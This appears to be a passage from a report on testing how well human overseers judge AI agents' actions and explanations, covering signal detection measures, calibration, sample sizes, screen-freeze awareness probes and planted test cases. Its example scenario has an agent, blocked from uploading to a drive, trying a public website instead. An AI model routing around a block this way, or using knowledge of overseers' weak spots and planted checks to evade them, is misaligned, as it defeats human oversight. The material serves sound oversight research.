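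People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Most of the relevant studies found no significant link between how aware people said they were and how well they answered questions about the situation. In one study, people's ratings of their awareness were higher when they were more confident in their answers, but lower when those answers were more accurate. People who happen to do well may also rate their awareness higher afterwards because they decide they understood what was going on.

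Ratings are still worth collecting because overseers may stop opening explanations they find tiresome. Sanneman and Shah recommend measuring workload and trust as well as what people understood. A team could use ratings to choose between two designs that do equally well on accuracy.

### Separating good judgement from caution

An explanation can raise the hit rate just by making overseers stop more actions of every kind, including harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates this effect from a real improvement in judgement. It assumes that dangerous actions usually look more dangerous to the overseer than harmless ones do, and that the overseer stops every action that looks more dangerous than some cut-off.

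Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones. To catch more without extra false alarms, the overseer has to get better at telling the two apart. A more informative cue could help with that, while a red banner might only lower the cut-off.

Roth and colleagues explain that the cut-off depends on how common the danger is and how serious each kind of mistake is. An airport screener will ask for a second look at many harmless bags rather than miss a weapon. A crew will want much stronger evidence before firing on an aircraft that might be civilian.

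The formulas use z, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | Dangerous actions stopped ÷ all dangerous actions |
| False alarm rate (F) | Harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions |
| Sensitivity (d') | z(H) − z(F) |
| Response bias (c) | −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] |
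| Calibration score | For each level of confidence, the share of decisions made at that level × the gap between confidence and accuracy, all added up |
| Expected cost per case | p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm + cost of reading time |

A d' of 0 means that the overseer can't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, and a higher d' means that they distinguish them better. A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to stop actions, and a negative c means that they stop actions readily. In the cost formula, p is the share of cases that are dangerous. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, its z is infinite, so analysts often add half a case to the number stopped and one to the total before calculating each rate.

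d' combines each group's two rates from the convoy experiment into one number. Calculated from the average rates, d' was about 1.4 for people who saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, 2.2 for those who also saw a reason, and 1.7 for those who saw the reason and the age of the report.

Calibration needs a separate score because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose an overseer makes 60 decisions at 70% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. They make another 40 at 90% confidence and get 28 right, which is 70%, so they are slightly less accurate when they are more confident. Average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 73%, so the overall gap is only 5 points. The calibration score instead averages the gaps at each confidence level, weighted by the share of decisions, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points, where 0 would be perfect.

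### A hit rate of 13.6%

Suppose Anthropic's testers, with their hit rate of 13.6%, had a false alarm rate equal to the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject. Their sensitivity would be:

d' = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78, or about 0.8

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different groups. Some of the prompts that ordinary users rejected may also have been dangerous, so 3% isn't strictly a false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on that figure. With a false alarm rate of 1%, d' would be about 1.2, and with 6% it would be about 0.5.

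The same figures give a response bias of about 1.5, which means the testers were strongly reluctant to stop anything. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have stopped about 65% of the dangerous commands and 35% of the harmless ones. Few teams could tolerate that many false alarms, but the comparison suggests that a low hit rate can come from a habit of approving as well as from an inability to see danger. The two causes need different remedies.

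### How many overseers a test needs

Suppose a team hopes that a new explanation will raise the hit rate from 13.6% to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there isn't one. If each overseer judges one dangerous case, the number needed for each design is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.136 × 0.864 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ (0.25 − 0.136)² ≈ 185

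The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Comparing two designs takes about 370 overseers in total. Detecting a rise half as large, to 19.3%, would take about 1,320, or 660 per design.

The team needs fewer overseers if each one judges more dangerous cases, but it needs more judgements in total because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. With ten dangerous cases each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the team needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgements as it would with one case each. That comes to about 516 judgements, which 52 overseers could supply.

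Many teams have fewer overseers than that. They can still run a small test to find sentences that people misread, but finding no significant difference between two designs doesn't prove that they work equally well.

### What false confidence looks like in the results

In this invented example, two groups judge the same kinds of case, but one group sees a longer explanation. Each row of the first table covers 100 judgements per group.

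| Actions that overseers stopped | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the check had blocked them | 80 | 84 |
| Dangerous, but the check had passed them | 50 | 36 |
| Harmless, but the check had blocked them | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless, and the check had passed them | 10 | 8 |

| Measure | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the check | 65% | 75% |
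| Hit rate | 65% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% |
| Average confidence when right | 73% | 86% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 63% | 78% |
| Average confidence overall | 70% | 83% |

The longer explanation raised confidence by 13 points on correct decisions and by 15 points on wrong ones, while accuracy fell from 70% to 63%. This pattern indicates false confidence, because a useful explanation would make people more sure when they are right and less sure when they are wrong.

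If the team had tested only correct blocks, it would have chosen the longer explanation. With it, the hit rate on those blocks rose from 80% to 84%, and the overseers felt more confident. But the longer explanation worsened their judgement when the check was wrong.

More agreement can be reasonable. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), someone working with an alerting system does best with two cut-offs for judging something dangerous, a lower one when the system has raised an alert and a higher one when it hasn't. A team should therefore also calculate d' separately for blocked and passed actions. In this example, d' falls from 1.09 to 0.74 for blocked actions and from 1.28 to 1.05 for passed ones, so the longer explanation made people worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, beyond any shift in their cut-offs.

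In a good result, people get better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. In the vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues, giving reasons led people to accept more of the good plans and raised the rate of correct rejections by 12%, according to the National Academies. Adding information about uncertainty raised that rate by another 14%.

Expected cost can change the choice again. Suppose the overseers will review only blocked actions, of which one in six is dangerous. A missed danger takes two hours to repair, and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Leaving out reading time, the cost per case is:

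- Short explanation: 1/6 × 20% × 120 + 5/6 × 40% × 10 = 7.3 minutes
- Long explanation: 1/6 × 16% × 120 + 5/6 × 60% × 10 = 8.2 minutes
- Upholding every block without reading anything: 5/6 × 10 = 8.3 minutes

If the long explanation takes even ten seconds to read, the team would do better to uphold every block without reading it. If a missed danger took 20 hours to repair, the team would lose 37 minutes per case with the long explanation and about 43 with the short one, but only 8.3 by upholding every block. In that case, the team should stop asking overseers to make this decision until they can judge much better.

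### Freezing the work to ask what people know

Decisions can show that a design fails without showing why. In a simulation of a proposed air traffic control system, errors in keeping aircraft apart didn't differ significantly from those under the old system. But when researchers paused the simulation to ask questions, the controllers were aware of fewer aircraft and knew less about where those aircraft were going.

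Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screens, and asks what the participant perceives, understands and expects, then compares the answers with what was really happening.

Moens and colleagues summarise the usual rules for freezes. The first freeze comes at least three minutes into the task, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each scenario has at least two or three freezes, each lasting no more than two minutes and including about 10 to 15 questions. Participants do a few practice runs first. Researchers score the three levels separately, since a combined score can hide the problem.

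For the blocked upload, an overseer could work on an ordinary task while a simulated agent runs. The simulation would sometimes freeze just after the overseer has read a message and before they reply, and sometimes when nothing has happened, so that they can't predict the freezes. The questions asked during the freezes use the first layer and the invented reasons layer for the upload.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | What to fix if many people get it wrong |
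|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Where did the agent try to send the report after the drive refused it? | A public website | The destination is hard to spot |
| Perceive | What is the agent doing now? | Waiting for a reply | The agent's state is missing or unclear |
| Understand | Did the check know whether you had agreed to a public post? | No, it assumed that you had not | The doubt is too vague |
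| Understand | May this report be public? | The message does not say | The wording suggests more than the evidence supports |
| Expect | What will the agent probably do if you tell it to find another way? | Try another website | The forecast is missing or too general |
| Expect | If you log in again, will the check let the agent retry the drive? | Probably | The overseer can't see which reply would work |

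The question about whether the report may be public tests for false confidence. Someone who answers with a firm "no" has treated the block as proof that the report is confidential. A variant of the method also asks how sure people are of each answer, which would make such mistakes easier to find.

Writing good questions takes work. For *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, researchers wrote 35 questions for emergency nurses, dropped five after a pilot, and dropped three more after three experts reviewed the rest, leaving 27. A team would probably have to repeat this process for each main kind of intervention, since questions about an upload won't fit a deletion.

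The method has better evidence than the alternatives. It detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. However, Moens and colleagues caution that all the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Critics also argue that the questions can change what people pay attention to next.

Hiding the screen makes the questions a test of memory, but layered explanations include a record layer so that overseers don't have to remember everything. The questions should therefore cover only facts that overseers need to remember to choose a reply, not details such as file names.

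Researchers cannot freeze live work in this way, but they can ask one question at a time with the screen still visible and measure how quickly people answer. This method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. It can also miss the moments when people know least, because they can put off a question until they are less busy.

### Conditions that make a test misleading

People tend to miss very rare signals, and dangerous cases are usually far more common in a test than at work, so hit rates from a test will probably be too high. About 34% of the commands in the browser game were threats, and players caught roughly two thirds of them, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The game's author warns that the mix was unrealistic. The players also knew they were looking for threats, so the mix probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

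Testing with a realistic mix of safe and dangerous prompts takes a lot of time. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, getting 185 judgements of dangerous prompts requires 18,500 judgements in total for each design. At 15 seconds a prompt, an overseer would take 25 minutes, on average, to reach a dangerous one. A sensible compromise is to compare several designs using a mix with many dangerous prompts, then test the best two using a mix with few.

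People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. A team can at least hide what it is measuring by giving overseers a real task to finish, as Anthropic's vendor did. It should get their consent to some concealment beforehand and explain the purpose afterwards. The team can then compare how often overseers open the deeper layers in the test and at work. If they open the record for half the cases in the test but almost never at work, any benefit that depends on the record won't carry over to their work.

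People may pay more attention to a new design just because it is new. To allow for this, the team can let people use each design for a week or two before scoring anything. It can also give the comparison group a panel that looks new but contains the old text.

A test with 12 cases would miss most of the effect of fatigue, because the decline among Anthropic's testers came over dozens of prompts. The dangerous cases should appear at random points, with some after the fiftieth prompt. The team should avoid a countdown unless overseers face one in their actual work. In the browser game, players missed more threats towards the end of a session, but time was also running out, so the author couldn't tell whether fatigue or hurry was the cause.

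### Planted cases after release

An explanation that works in a test may stop working as overseers get used to it or the agent changes. A team can keep measuring its effect during live work by occasionally having the system show an overseer a planted message about an action, where the team already knows the right answer. As in Anthropic's study, only the text is false, so approving it runs nothing dangerous. The overseer should learn straight afterwards that the case was planted and what the right answer was, because otherwise they might spend an hour investigating a leak that never happened.

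The team should also plant harmless cases with mistaken blocks. If it plants only dangerous ones, overseers who uphold everything will get perfect scores.

Judgements of planted cases build up slowly. An overseer meets an estimated 25 real dangers a year, or about one every ten working days. Planting even one danger in the same period doubles that rate, which may make overseers more alert. With one planted danger per overseer every ten working days, 40 overseers would need more than nine weeks to supply 185 judgements. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 25% to 13.6%, the team would have to compare two periods of that length, or longer ones if each person's answers resemble each other.

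Overseers need about 15 hours to work through 185 planted cases, at five minutes per case including the feedback. Writing the cases may take longer, because colleagues will talk about the ones they have seen, which makes those cases hard to reuse. A planted block can also delay real work if the agent waits for the answer.

The record layer makes it harder to plant messages, because an overseer who checks one against the log will find no matching action. The most careful people will therefore discover the trick. To prevent this, the team can show the overseer a separate copy of the log with the planted entries added, marked in a place only the test team can see. This is safer than adding false entries to the original, which nobody could then fully trust in a real investigation.

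Overseers also need to know that planting happens and what the results are for. Reporting only group results eases the fear of performance reviews, but then the team can't offer extra training to the people who need it.

Experts should also judge a random sample of the overseers' real decisions, including approvals. If the overseers catch most planted dangers but keep missing real ones that the experts find, the overseers have probably learned to recognise the planted cases, and the team needs to write new ones.
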